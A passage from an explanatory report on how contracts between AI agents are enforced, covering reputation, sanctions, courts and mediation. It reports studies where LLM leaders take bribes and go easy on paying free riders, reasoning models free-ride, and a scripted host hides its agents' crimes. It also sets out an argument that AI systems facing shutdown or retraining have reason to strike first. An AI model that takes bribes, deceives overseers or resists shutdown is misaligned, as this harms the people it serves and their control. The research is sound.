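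*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test, because no two agents meet twice and only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient can then post a public message about it, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism. In theory, cooperation can last if δ, the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff, is at least c/b, because an agent that gives now loses c and gains b in the next round, when it is the recipient. Universal defection is also an equilibrium.

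Without gossip, none of the four reasoning models gave anything. With gossip and a δ of 0.99, their cooperation rates ranged from 69% for Qwen3-235B to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. These models mostly stopped cooperating when the game had a known end, which suggests they were responding to incentives and not simply to friendly messages. Some chat models cooperated even when it was not to their advantage.

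Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents were not told what the digits meant, and several models did worse than with full messages even when they were told. A record in words may therefore be more useful than a score, because it can include the reason for a refusal. The experiment did not test a structured record of each deal's terms and outcome, which might work as well as one in words.

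In another test, two colluding agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. That defence would be weaker in a large market, where an agent may have no previous experience with anyone it deals with.

Other results are less encouraging. In *CoopEval*, reputation recovered only 32% of the possible gains from cooperation, or 23% with fuller histories, compared with 59% for repeated play. In a single-run marketplace simulation from *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), honest traders earned less with public scores (1,105) than without them (1,209).

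### Public registries and fake reviews

The main attempt to give real agents portable reputations is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for blockchain registries that went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It defines one registry for identities, one for feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every identity and feedback record on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and found no working deployment of the registry for independent checks.

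More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a dishonest buyer could in principle acquire an honest agent's identity and its record.

An agent's owner cannot rate it, but can get around this rule by opening another account. Anyone else can leave feedback without having dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain included no proof of payment and no link to a task. Reviewers also use different scales, and the registry's built-in summary takes a simple average of numbers that can be almost any size. To move an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a target τ, an attacker needs a single rating of

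(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0. Capping ratings at 100 gives limited protection, because most agents have few ratings. One extra perfect rating would raise the median agent's average to 90. Submitting a rating on Base costs about $0.0027, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments.

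To look for collusion, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first funded each reviewer. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as belonging to groups with a common funder. Removing their feedback would leave 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents, respectively, with no feedback. A common funder does not prove collusion, since a platform might set up accounts for unrelated customers. However, many of the larger groups also gave similar scores with identical labels to one agent after another.

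The standard warns against averaging all feedback and expects users to choose which reviewers to trust. But Xiong and colleagues say the services that would rate reviewers do not yet exist. They recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of a real transaction.

Requiring proof of payment would help against fake reviews, but a supplier can buy its own dataset through a second account and get back the money, minus any marketplace fee. If the marketplace kept 5% of a price of 7, each fake review would cost the supplier 0.35, so 20 of them would cost 7, as much as it could take from one buyer.

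*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a different defence, based on how much trust honest agents extend to others. Fake identities can vouch for each other without limit, but this does not increase the total trust that honest agents extend to the group. If that total is 20, a thousand fake accounts together can draw on no more than 20, the same as a single account could. An honest newcomer that nobody trusts yet would have no trust to draw on.

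## Sanctions by other agents, authorities and the environment

A bad reputation hurts a cheat only by reducing its future trade, while a sanction takes something from it directly. A peer, such as a cheated buyer, can impose one by spending its own money to harm the supplier. An authority, such as a marketplace operator, can fine or exclude the supplier. The environment can impose a loss through fixed rules that freeze an account, deduct points or remove an agent from play. In CT-Bench, for example, a player that lacked a promised chip received a score of zero.

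### When a sanction deters

Suppose an agent gains g from a breach and then has to pay a fine F with probability p. If it decides by average payoff, the fine deters it only if

pF > g.

For the supplier in the dataset deal, g is 4, so the fine must exceed 8 if the chance of detection is 50% and 40 if it is 10%. After detection, someone must also report the breach, prove it and collect the fine. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, p is about 0.41 and the fine must exceed about 9.8.

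A larger fine cannot always make up for a low p, because authorities also convict honest agents by mistake. If they do so with probability w, the condition becomes (p − w)F > g. With p at 10% and w at 5%, the fine must exceed 80. An honest supplier would then pay more than 4 on average in wrongful fines, which exceeds its profit of 3, so it would leave the market.

An environment's fixed rules can bring p close to 1 at almost no cost, but only for breaches that a program can recognise.

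### Who pays to punish

A peer that punishes bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose ten buyers deal with the same dishonest supplier. Making it stop would save each buyer 3 and cost 12 in total. The buyers would save 30 between them, but one that paid alone would lose 9. If the cost were only 2, any one buyer would gain 1 by paying it, but it would gain 3 if another buyer paid, so they might all wait. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which agents that keep the rules still prefer to leave the cost of enforcing them to others.

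People often pay to punish others even when they can't expect to benefit from it. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed this with a public-goods game in which four players get 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group gains 0.6. In one condition of their 2002 experiment, players could then spend a token to take three from someone else. The groups changed every round, so those who punished could not expect to benefit later. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, puts human contributions in the last round of such games at about 3 tokens without punishment and 15 with it.

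Punishment costs less if agents choose carefully where to use it. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) simulates simple players on a grid who tend to copy neighbours that earn more. Some punishers always imposed the same fine. Others doubled both the fine and their own cost, but only in groups where at least half the members already cooperated. These selective punishers eliminated defectors at fines about 15% lower than uniform punishers needed. When they instead doubled their fines in mostly uncooperative groups, they wasted their resources and died out.

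Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied communities that manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, found that the lasting ones tended to use graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with the seriousness of the breach and with repetition. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes using Ostrom's principles to keep AI agents within a firm working towards its goals. A small first penalty is easy to impose and does little harm to an agent that made an honest mistake. But a first fine below 4 leaves the supplier's first breach profitable, and an agent that can freely change its name can avoid the higher penalties because each breach looks like its first.

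### Learning agents that punish each other

Early experiments on sanctions between artificial agents used simulated worlds in which one agent could fire a beam that disabled another. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020) had agents forage for berries, some of which were poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so agents struggled to learn which berry had harmed them. They learned sooner if other agents punished them for eating it. When a harmless berry was also taboo, agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) explains that the pointless rule gave agents more practice at enforcement, which they then applied to the rule against the poisonous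 berry. The benefit appeared in the middle stages of learning, so it may be small for a language model that has already learned what a rule is.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, had agents work out the rules from one another's punishments, which they gave by firing a beam. The first hit froze the target for 25 steps and marked it. A second hit while the mark lasted removed the target for 25 steps and deducted 10 points. The mark faded after 50 steps without a hit. The environment imposed these penalties only when another agent triggered them.

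Each agent saw every punishment in the game and learned to predict what the group would punish. It earned extra reward when its punishments matched its prediction and lost reward when they didn't. The extra reward avoids the second-order problem by giving agents a motive to punish. A developer could build the same motive into its own agents, but not into a competitor's.

In one game, berries of each colour grew faster the more of that colour the agents had planted. Half the agents preferred red berries and half green. Groups that learned from punishments were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more on average even after losses from punishment. But some settled on blue, which nobody preferred, because the agents reinforced whatever pattern arose early.

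In a second game, agents that learned only from the punishments they witnessed did worse than agents that saw every punishment, which is an argument for public records. The researchers also had to stop updating the agents' predictions partway through training. Otherwise, earnings rose and then fell, possibly because agents saw no more examples of a behaviour once punishment had suppressed it, and forgot to punish it.

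*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that infer norms from others' behaviour and sustain them as the population changes, without any sanctions. An agent could learn a marketplace's norms this way, but the experiments do not show why a self-interested agent would comply with them.

### Whether language models will pay to enforce rules

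Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let language models choose whether to join a group with sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, each with its own pot that grew by a factor of 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group could also spend up to 20 tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The prompts did not tell agents to maximise their earnings.

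The human figures in the table come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. A free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
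| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The first four models, which answer without extended reasoning, never free-rode. Three of them nearly always chose the sanctioning group but rarely punished anyone, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. Fear of punishment is therefore unlikely to explain why these models cooperated. Rewards can't have contributed much to their earnings, since a reward only moves a token from one agent to another.

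Many of the reasoning models free-rode. In one case, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Nobody had told it to do that, so obedience explains less here than in the catering game. But o3-mini at medium effort always joined the sanctioning group and never free-rode, so reasoning did not always lead to free-riding. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from single runs, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

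Teo stayed closer to Fehr and Gächter's design, with four players, 20 tokens a round and the option to pay one token to remove three from another player. The players were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Punishment raised human contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. Receiving punishment in one round had almost no connection with punishing others in the next, so the agents do not seem to have been taking revenge. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

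Teo warns that the results on who was punished were unstable and need replication. The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters, and current agents are far more capable. Still, the results show a danger in letting agents sanction each other, because punishing compliant agents gives them a reason to stop complying.

### A leader that takes payments

An authority whose job is to punish avoids the second-order problem, but agents then have a reason to pay it for leniency. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) studied this in 4,320 public-goods games, each with five players and 15 rounds. Each player received 10 points a round. One player was the leader throughout and could fine the others at no cost to itself. In some games, the other players could also offer the leader a payment with a private note. The leader could accept the payment and still fine the sender.

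All the agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff. Some leaders also had to maximise the group's earnings, and some had to put the group first if the two aims conflicted.

When payments were possible, GPT-5.6 Luna leaders with only the personal aim fined free riders who offered nothing an average of 7.7 points, and those who offered a payment 1.8. Leaders told to put the group first also fined free riders less if they offered a payment, 0.7 points compared with 2.3. Members that paid and escaped a fine usually kept paying and free-riding. When a leader refused an offer, the member contributed an average of 1.2 to 2.9 points more in the next round.

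The researchers then replaced one member with a scripted free rider that offered the leader one point every round. In some of these games, everyone could also see past contributions, offers, acceptances and fines. The table shows average group earnings per round with GPT-5.6 Luna in all the other roles. If nobody contributed and the leader imposed no fines, the group would earn 50.

| Leader's aim | No payments | Payments allowed | Paying free rider | Paying free rider, public record |
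|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 92.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Own payoff and group's | 84.8 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| Group first | 97.2 | 91.8 | 74.7 | 72.1 |

The public record lowered earnings further, although the drop was not statistically significant for leaders that put the group first. Members could now see that giving the leader one point a round led to leniency, and their own offers to the leader rose 9- to 16-fold from a very low level.

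With Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, members almost never offered payments, and leaders generally gave no discount to those that did. The public record still lowered earnings by 4.5% to 8.6% when the scripted free rider was present. This was partly due to excessive punishment, since every fine reduced the group's total and no fine could change the scripted player's behaviour.

Leaders told to maximise their own payoff had an obvious reason to protect a source of income. That reason does less to excuse the leaders told to put the group first. A marketplace operator that earns fees from the agents it polices has a similar conflict of interest, even if nobody offers it a bribe.

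### Blocking and punishing in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared punishment with prevention in a simulated town, over 79 runs. Ten agents, all using the same Grok model, could work, talk, vote and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. These crimes raise the same problem of enforcement as breaches of contract. The researchers chose Grok as a hard case because all ten agents in an earlier simulated Grok town had died within four days.

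Prevention stopped every crime because the software refused the four actions. Punishment had mixed effects. In five runs without enforcement, the agents committed 191 crimes. In five runs where victims and witnesses could report crimes and the town penalised proven offenders, they committed 267. One agent, Anchor, whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", committed most of the crimes in both sets of runs. With punishment, Anchor's crimes rose from 152 to 249, while the other nine agents' crimes fell from 39 to 18.

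In those runs, agents had to go to the police station to report a crime, and few did. When the researchers allowed reports from anywhere, agents still reported only about a third of crimes. Witness evidence proved 42% of reports, compared with 92% when the town kept a signed record of every action. Offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them, so helping to enforce a rule carried a risk of retaliation. Sanctioned agents typically offended again within one game hour, during which each agent takes one turn.

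Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute this mainly to Anchor's profile, since Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a loss. But the penalties were also too small. By their rough estimate, an offender gained 80 points of influence from an intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the average penalty per crime was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. To deter an agent that weighed these figures, the penalty for a proven report would have had to exceed about 240 points with the signed record or 500 with witnesses. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Anchor would have ignored a penalty that made crime unprofitable. The paper also cites *Law in Silico*, in which simulated crime fell when agents perceived punishment as more severe.

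Excluding Anchor from the town would have worked whatever its motives, because an agent that is shut out cannot offend there. Exclusion is much weaker when the same principal can send in a new copy under another name.

### Who checks the enforcer

In those tests, an honest program judged every report. For their last study, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let Anchor's organisation host the platform. While the host was honest, no agent committed a crime. The researchers then scripted the host to allow its own agents' crimes, delete them from the log and file false reports against the other organisations' agents. Over five runs, the host allowed 71 crimes. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against its own agents and all 55 of its false reports.

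In the alternative design, which had no host, each organisation checked every signed action for itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it, and a conviction depended on organisations other than the accused's. Under this design, the same attempts to cheat produced no crimes and no false convictions.

Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind this system, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data. The agents could not attack the protocol itself, and only one organisation was dishonest. If two organisations colluded, they might still be able to convict an innocent agent belonging to the third. Since an action needs the consent of every other organisation, a single organisation could presumably also block a competitor's legitimate trades. The scripted host did not try this.

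The agents did little to protect themselves from the dishonest host. Agents from the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. Although the rules allowed it, they never proposed removing an agent from the host's organisation. In the bribery game, members could see what the leader was doing but could not replace it or overturn its fines, and some responded by offering payments of their own. A public record therefore seems to need someone who can and will overrule the enforcer. In the town without a host, each organisation's software did this automatically.

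Such software can check only what the record contains. A dispute about whether the data was "clean" would still need a judge, and either side could offer the judge a payment, as members did to the leader in the bribery game.

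## What courts can and cannot enforce against an AI agent

A court can overrule a dishonest platform, which nobody in the simulated town could do, but it cannot enforce a judgment directly against an agent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that AI agents cannot pay damages or appear in court. A claim over a contract between two agents therefore has to be brought against the people or firms behind them.

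### Who has to answer for the deal

The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. Colorado's version, *Automated transaction* in the Colorado Revised Statutes, adds that the ordinary law determines those terms. If the dataset agents agree on a price of 7 overnight, the buyer's firm can't escape the contract merely because no employee saw it.

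The Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), takes effect only where a state enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another way to attribute an automated system's actions, the law attributes an action to whoever used the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. The official guide describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A firm that rents an agent from an AI company will therefore probably be responsible for the agent's deals. Other law governs any claim the firm has against the AI company.

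Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* describes a case in which a customer relied on wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a mistake

Attributing a program's agreement to its operator may not settle a dispute if the terms are absurd. Such an agreement came before the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that one of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. The software needed a price even when the exchange listed no usable orders, so Boonen set a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether.

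In April 2017, an oversight during a password change cut off Quoine's pricing program from outside market data, which left few orders on the exchange. The exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

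Singapore law can release a party from a contract if it was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew. It may also do so if the other side did not know but should have, and took unfair advantage. Neither company's staff knew about the trades when the programs made them, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. It asked whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The majority answered no, because he had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions. It also held that the customers were wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing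 the trades.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a person in Boonen's position would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen himself reacted the next morning with an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and saw no reason to enforce an obvious error that Quoine could easily correct.

The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. A language model may respond differently each time, and usually nobody has programmed the price it will accept. Suppose the buyer's agent offers 70 for the dataset instead of 7, and the supplier's agent writes in its reasoning that this must be a slip, then accepts. No person at the supplier knew about the slip, so the majority's approach would probably hold the buyer to the contract unless someone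 had set up the agent to exploit such errors. Mance's approach would probably release the buyer.

Under an optional article of the Model Law, the supplier could not rely on the offer of 70 if the buyer could not reasonably have expected its agent to make it, and the supplier knew or should have known that. This would help the buyer only if a court decided that the supplier should have known what its agent noticed. A buyer that knew its agent often misplaced decimal points might also lose this protection, because it could reasonably have expected the error.

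### An instrument or an agent in law

Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter for the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, argues that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense but "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews her argument. Legal agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, in which the agent owes the principal duties of loyalty and can be liable for losses it causes. Software is not a person and has no assets to pay for those losses.

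The difference matters when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a user tells an agent to spend at most $400 on concert tickets, and it spends $600. Under agency law, the seller can hold the user to the purchase if the user's own conduct led the seller to reasonably believe the agent was authorized to make it. DeMott thinks this doctrine of apparent authority could be useful even though the software is not a legal agent. Mik replies that the doctrine may be redundant, because the user of a tool is responsible for it anyway. The doctrine also requires the seller to see the agent and its user as separate entities, and Mik doubts that this happens when both sides are software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) noted that courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI systems.

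Whether the law classifies the AI as an agent could also decide the case of the mistaken offer. Agency law treats a principal as knowing the relevant facts that its agent knows, so a court would treat the supplier as knowing about the slip. But the court might also treat it as knowing anything else its agent had processed. Mik is wary of this because it is hard to establish what a neural network "knows". A note in the agent's written reasoning is easier to find than a fact stored in its weights.

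Others want to adapt agency law to AI. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) uses agency law to identify where delegation to AI agents goes wrong, and argues that visibility and liability will require new legal and technical infrastructure. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes updating agency law over time and creating a new kind of venue for disputes. These proposals are compatible with much of DeMott's argument, since a legislature could borrow some rules from agency law without treating software as a person.

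### Giving AI systems rights of their own

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go much further. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that some future AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. Their case rests on human safety and does not require that AI systems be conscious. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Future AI systems may have goals that conflict with people's goals, and enough power to do serious harm in pursuing them.
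2. People can now lawfully switch off such a system, retrain it or take whatever it produces. The system therefore has a reason to disable people first, and people who expect this have a reason to act before it does.
3. If neither side can make a credible promise to hold back, each does better by attacking whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
4. Both sides could gain from trade, but a system that cannot enforce a promise or keep what it earns has little reason to work for payment.
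5. Contract and property rights would make such trade possible. Each side would then lose the gains from future trade by attacking, and so would have a reason to keep the peace.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and each side gets 1 if both attack. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does. Suppose peace also brings each side 0.5 from trade in every period, and any attack ends trade for good. Keeping the peace with a peaceful partner is then worth 3 + 0.5/(1 − δ), which is at least 5 if the discount factor δ is at least 0.75. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

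The argument is weakest where the AI system is very powerful. Such a system might gain more by seizing people's resources than by trading with them, although even a system that is better than people at everything can gain from trade, because its time is better spent on some tasks than on others. If trade were worth only 0.1 per period, δ would have to be at least 0.95. Property would also give a hostile system money to spend on an attack. Finally, the argument holds only if the system believes that courts would protect its rights against people and that legislatures would not later repeal them.

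Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. The law has long recognised nonhuman persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but they act through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. An AI agent may act without any such officeholder.

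A principal could also exploit limited legal capacity by putting risky contracts in the name of an agent with almost no money, which would in effect make Air Canada's argument lawful. Compulsory insurance or a minimum deposit would reduce this danger. Incorporation already offers something similar to limited legal capacity. The agents in ClawBank's demonstration contracted through companies, an arrangement in which the company is the legal person and the agent remains its tool.

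### Words and code in front of a judge

Courts are familiar with contracts in ordinary language and can apply a term like "reasonable quality" or fill gaps with implied terms. When a contract involves code, a court may first have to work out what the parties agreed to. The American Arbitration Association's *Smart Contracts* explains that code could be the agreement itself, evidence of performance or just a tool for carrying out a separate written agreement. Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because its terms are in code, but ordinary law still governs how to interpret them.

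In the Quoine case, the programs had worked as designed, so the court also had to examine the accompanying text. The terms of Quoine's exchange described a filled order as "irreversible", while a separate risk statement on its website said Quoine could cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court found that no term of the contract, express or implied, gave Quoine a right to cancel.

Completed transfers can also be hard to undo. Quoine could reverse the trades because it controlled the accounts, whereas the DAO's members needed most of a network to agree. A court usually cannot reverse a blockchain transfer itself. It can order the recipient to return the money, but that helps only if the recipient can be identified, is within the court's reach and is able to pay.

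Automatic execution also changes who has to sue. An unpaid supplier must go to court if the buyer only promised to pay, but when code releases the payment, a buyer who receives bad data must sue instead. The party that already has the money can wait, so the choice between a promise and automatic payment can matter even if a court would eventually reach the same decision.

### Proving what the agents agreed to

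A claim for breach generally does not require proof that the breach was deliberate. A supplier that sends worthless goods by accident is as liable as one that does so on purpose, so a court can often rule on the claim without deciding what an agent intended. Intent and knowledge matter more in claims of fraud or mistake. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and used, but left the question to judges.

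The claimant still has to prove what the terms were, that the other side accepted them and that it failed to perform. Logs can help, but they may belong to an outside provider that is entitled to keep them confidential, and the two sides' records may conflict. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, the association's president, Bridget McCormack, worries more about fake documents than fake videos, because almost every dispute depends on a document.

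To address part of this problem, the association and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol on June 24, 2026. The protocol is an open standard for finding a transaction's legal terms and later proving what they were. *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026) lists Google, IBM and Circle among the other founding contributors.

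In a pre-launch draft, the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires a service to publish one small file at a fixed location on its website. The file needs only one entry, the address of a downloadable document containing the terms. A service can add more for larger deals:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Informational | The agent can find the terms, and going ahead counts as implied consent |
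| Provable | A hash shows whether anyone has changed the document |
| Signed | A digital signature ties a particular party to those terms |
| Integrated | Links to arbitration, escrow or other remedies |

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a process in which an agent retrieves the terms before it commits and checks them against the hash quoted for the deal. The payment record includes the hash, as in Grigg's Ricardian contract, so either side can later use its own copy to prove what the terms were. The parties can also choose the governing law and a way to resolve disputes.

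The association states that the protocol does not itself make an agreement enforceable. The protocol also does not address hallucinations, other model errors or whether an agent had authority to make the deal. For the dataset agents, it could prove that the contract called for "clean" records by Friday, but not whether the records were clean. At the informational level, it would not even prove which version of the terms the agents saw. The association sells arbitration, so it has an interest in a standard that encourages parties to name an arbitrator.

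### When the claim costs more than the deal

Even a perfect record doesn't make it worthwhile to sue over a small sum. Contract damages normally aim to leave the victim as well off as if the contract had been performed. If the supplier takes 7 and delivers nothing, it owes the buyer 10, which is the 7 back plus the buyer's lost gain of 3. If the supplier has a probability p of having to pay, it makes 7 − 10p on average by cheating and 3 by performing, so damages deter cheating if p is above 0.4.

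A buyer that takes the data without paying owes only the price in damages. If p is the probability that it loses in court and pays, it gains 10 − 7p on average, compared with 3 if it pays as agreed. Damages alone therefore deter the buyer only if p is 1, although legal costs, interest and a bad reputation would add to the deterrent.

In practice p will be close to zero for small deals, because nobody spends hundreds of dollars to recover $10. A buyer cheated by the same supplier in 1,000 such deals could combine them in one claim for $10,000. But an agent could cheat 1,000 different buyers once each in an afternoon, long before any court heard the first case, and none of them would have a claim worth bringing alone.

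McCormack and the law professor David Hoffman expect courts to apply existing doctrines to such disputes, with costly and unpredictable results, according to the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*. The draft documents of the Legal Context Protocol treat arbitration as one option alongside escrow, reputation and checks before payment, and base the choice on the value of the deal and the cost of recourse.

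Litigation is more useful for large contracts between established firms, which have assets to lose and can be found. A principal that expects to be sued can run its agent through a company that holds almost nothing, then close the company when claims arrive. A deposit is safer for the other side because someone else already holds the money when the dispute begins.

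## Which mechanisms work when tested side by side

Most experiments on enforcement test one mechanism at a time, each with its own game and models, so their results are hard to compare. Two studies from 2026 tested several mechanisms on the same agents. Mediation did well in both, but their results for contracts differ. Payment contracts did best in *CoopEval*, a benchmark by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues. In a simulated market built by Ng and Shen, agents that could sign contracts earned slightly less than agents that could only talk.

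### How mediation works

A mediator is a third party that follows a published rule and acts for any agent that delegates its choice to it. Suppose the mediator in the dataset deal pays and delivers if both sides delegate, but if only one does, it neither pays nor delivers on that side's behalf. The table gives the payoffs, with the buyer's first.

| | Supplier delegates | Supplier delivers | Supplier does not deliver |
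|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer delegates** | 3, 3 | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer pays** | −7, 7 | 3, 3 | −7, 7 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | 0, 0 | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |

For each side, delegating is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other side does. If the supplier delegates, the buyer gets 3 by delegating too and 0 by keeping its money. Both therefore have a reason to delegate, and the deal goes through without a fine or a deposit.

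The most important rule covers what the mediator does when only one agent delegates. If the mediator delivered the data even when only the supplier had delegated, the buyer could refuse to delegate, keep its money and make 10.

### What CoopEval tested

Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four games. The first two were a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. The third was the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. Each seller gains by undercutting the other by 1, which drives rational players down to 2. The fourth was a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest another 4 with a partner. The partner quadruples whatever it receives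 and decides whether to share the proceeds without seeing the first player's choice.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played under these mechanisms:

- *Repetition.* The same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round, and saw their last three rounds.
- *Reputation.* Partners changed every round. In one version, agents saw each partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
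- *Mediation.* Each agent proposed a mediator, the agents voted, and each then chose whether to delegate to the winner.
- *Contracts.* Each agent proposed a payment for every action, and the agents voted. The winning contract applied only if everyone signed it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 2 each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 3 while its partner got 0. If a contract requires each player to pay 2 to a partner who cooperates, a player ends with 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, whatever its partner does.

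The researchers prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation. For any Nash equilibrium of the original game and any outcome that every player prefers to it, mediation and contracts can both achieve the better payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller reputation design can too, by the logic of the folk theorem, if another round is likely enough. In the proof for mediation, every player proposes the same mediator, votes only for that one and delegates to it if it wins. If another mediator wins, they all play the original equilibrium.

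The proof is weaker for the simpler reputation design and for any version that cuts off the history after a few rounds, as the experiments did. In these cases, it shows only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that no agent would carry out.

Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem leaves open how often any of them will work.

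### Equal in theory, unequal in practice

The table puts the average payoffs on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

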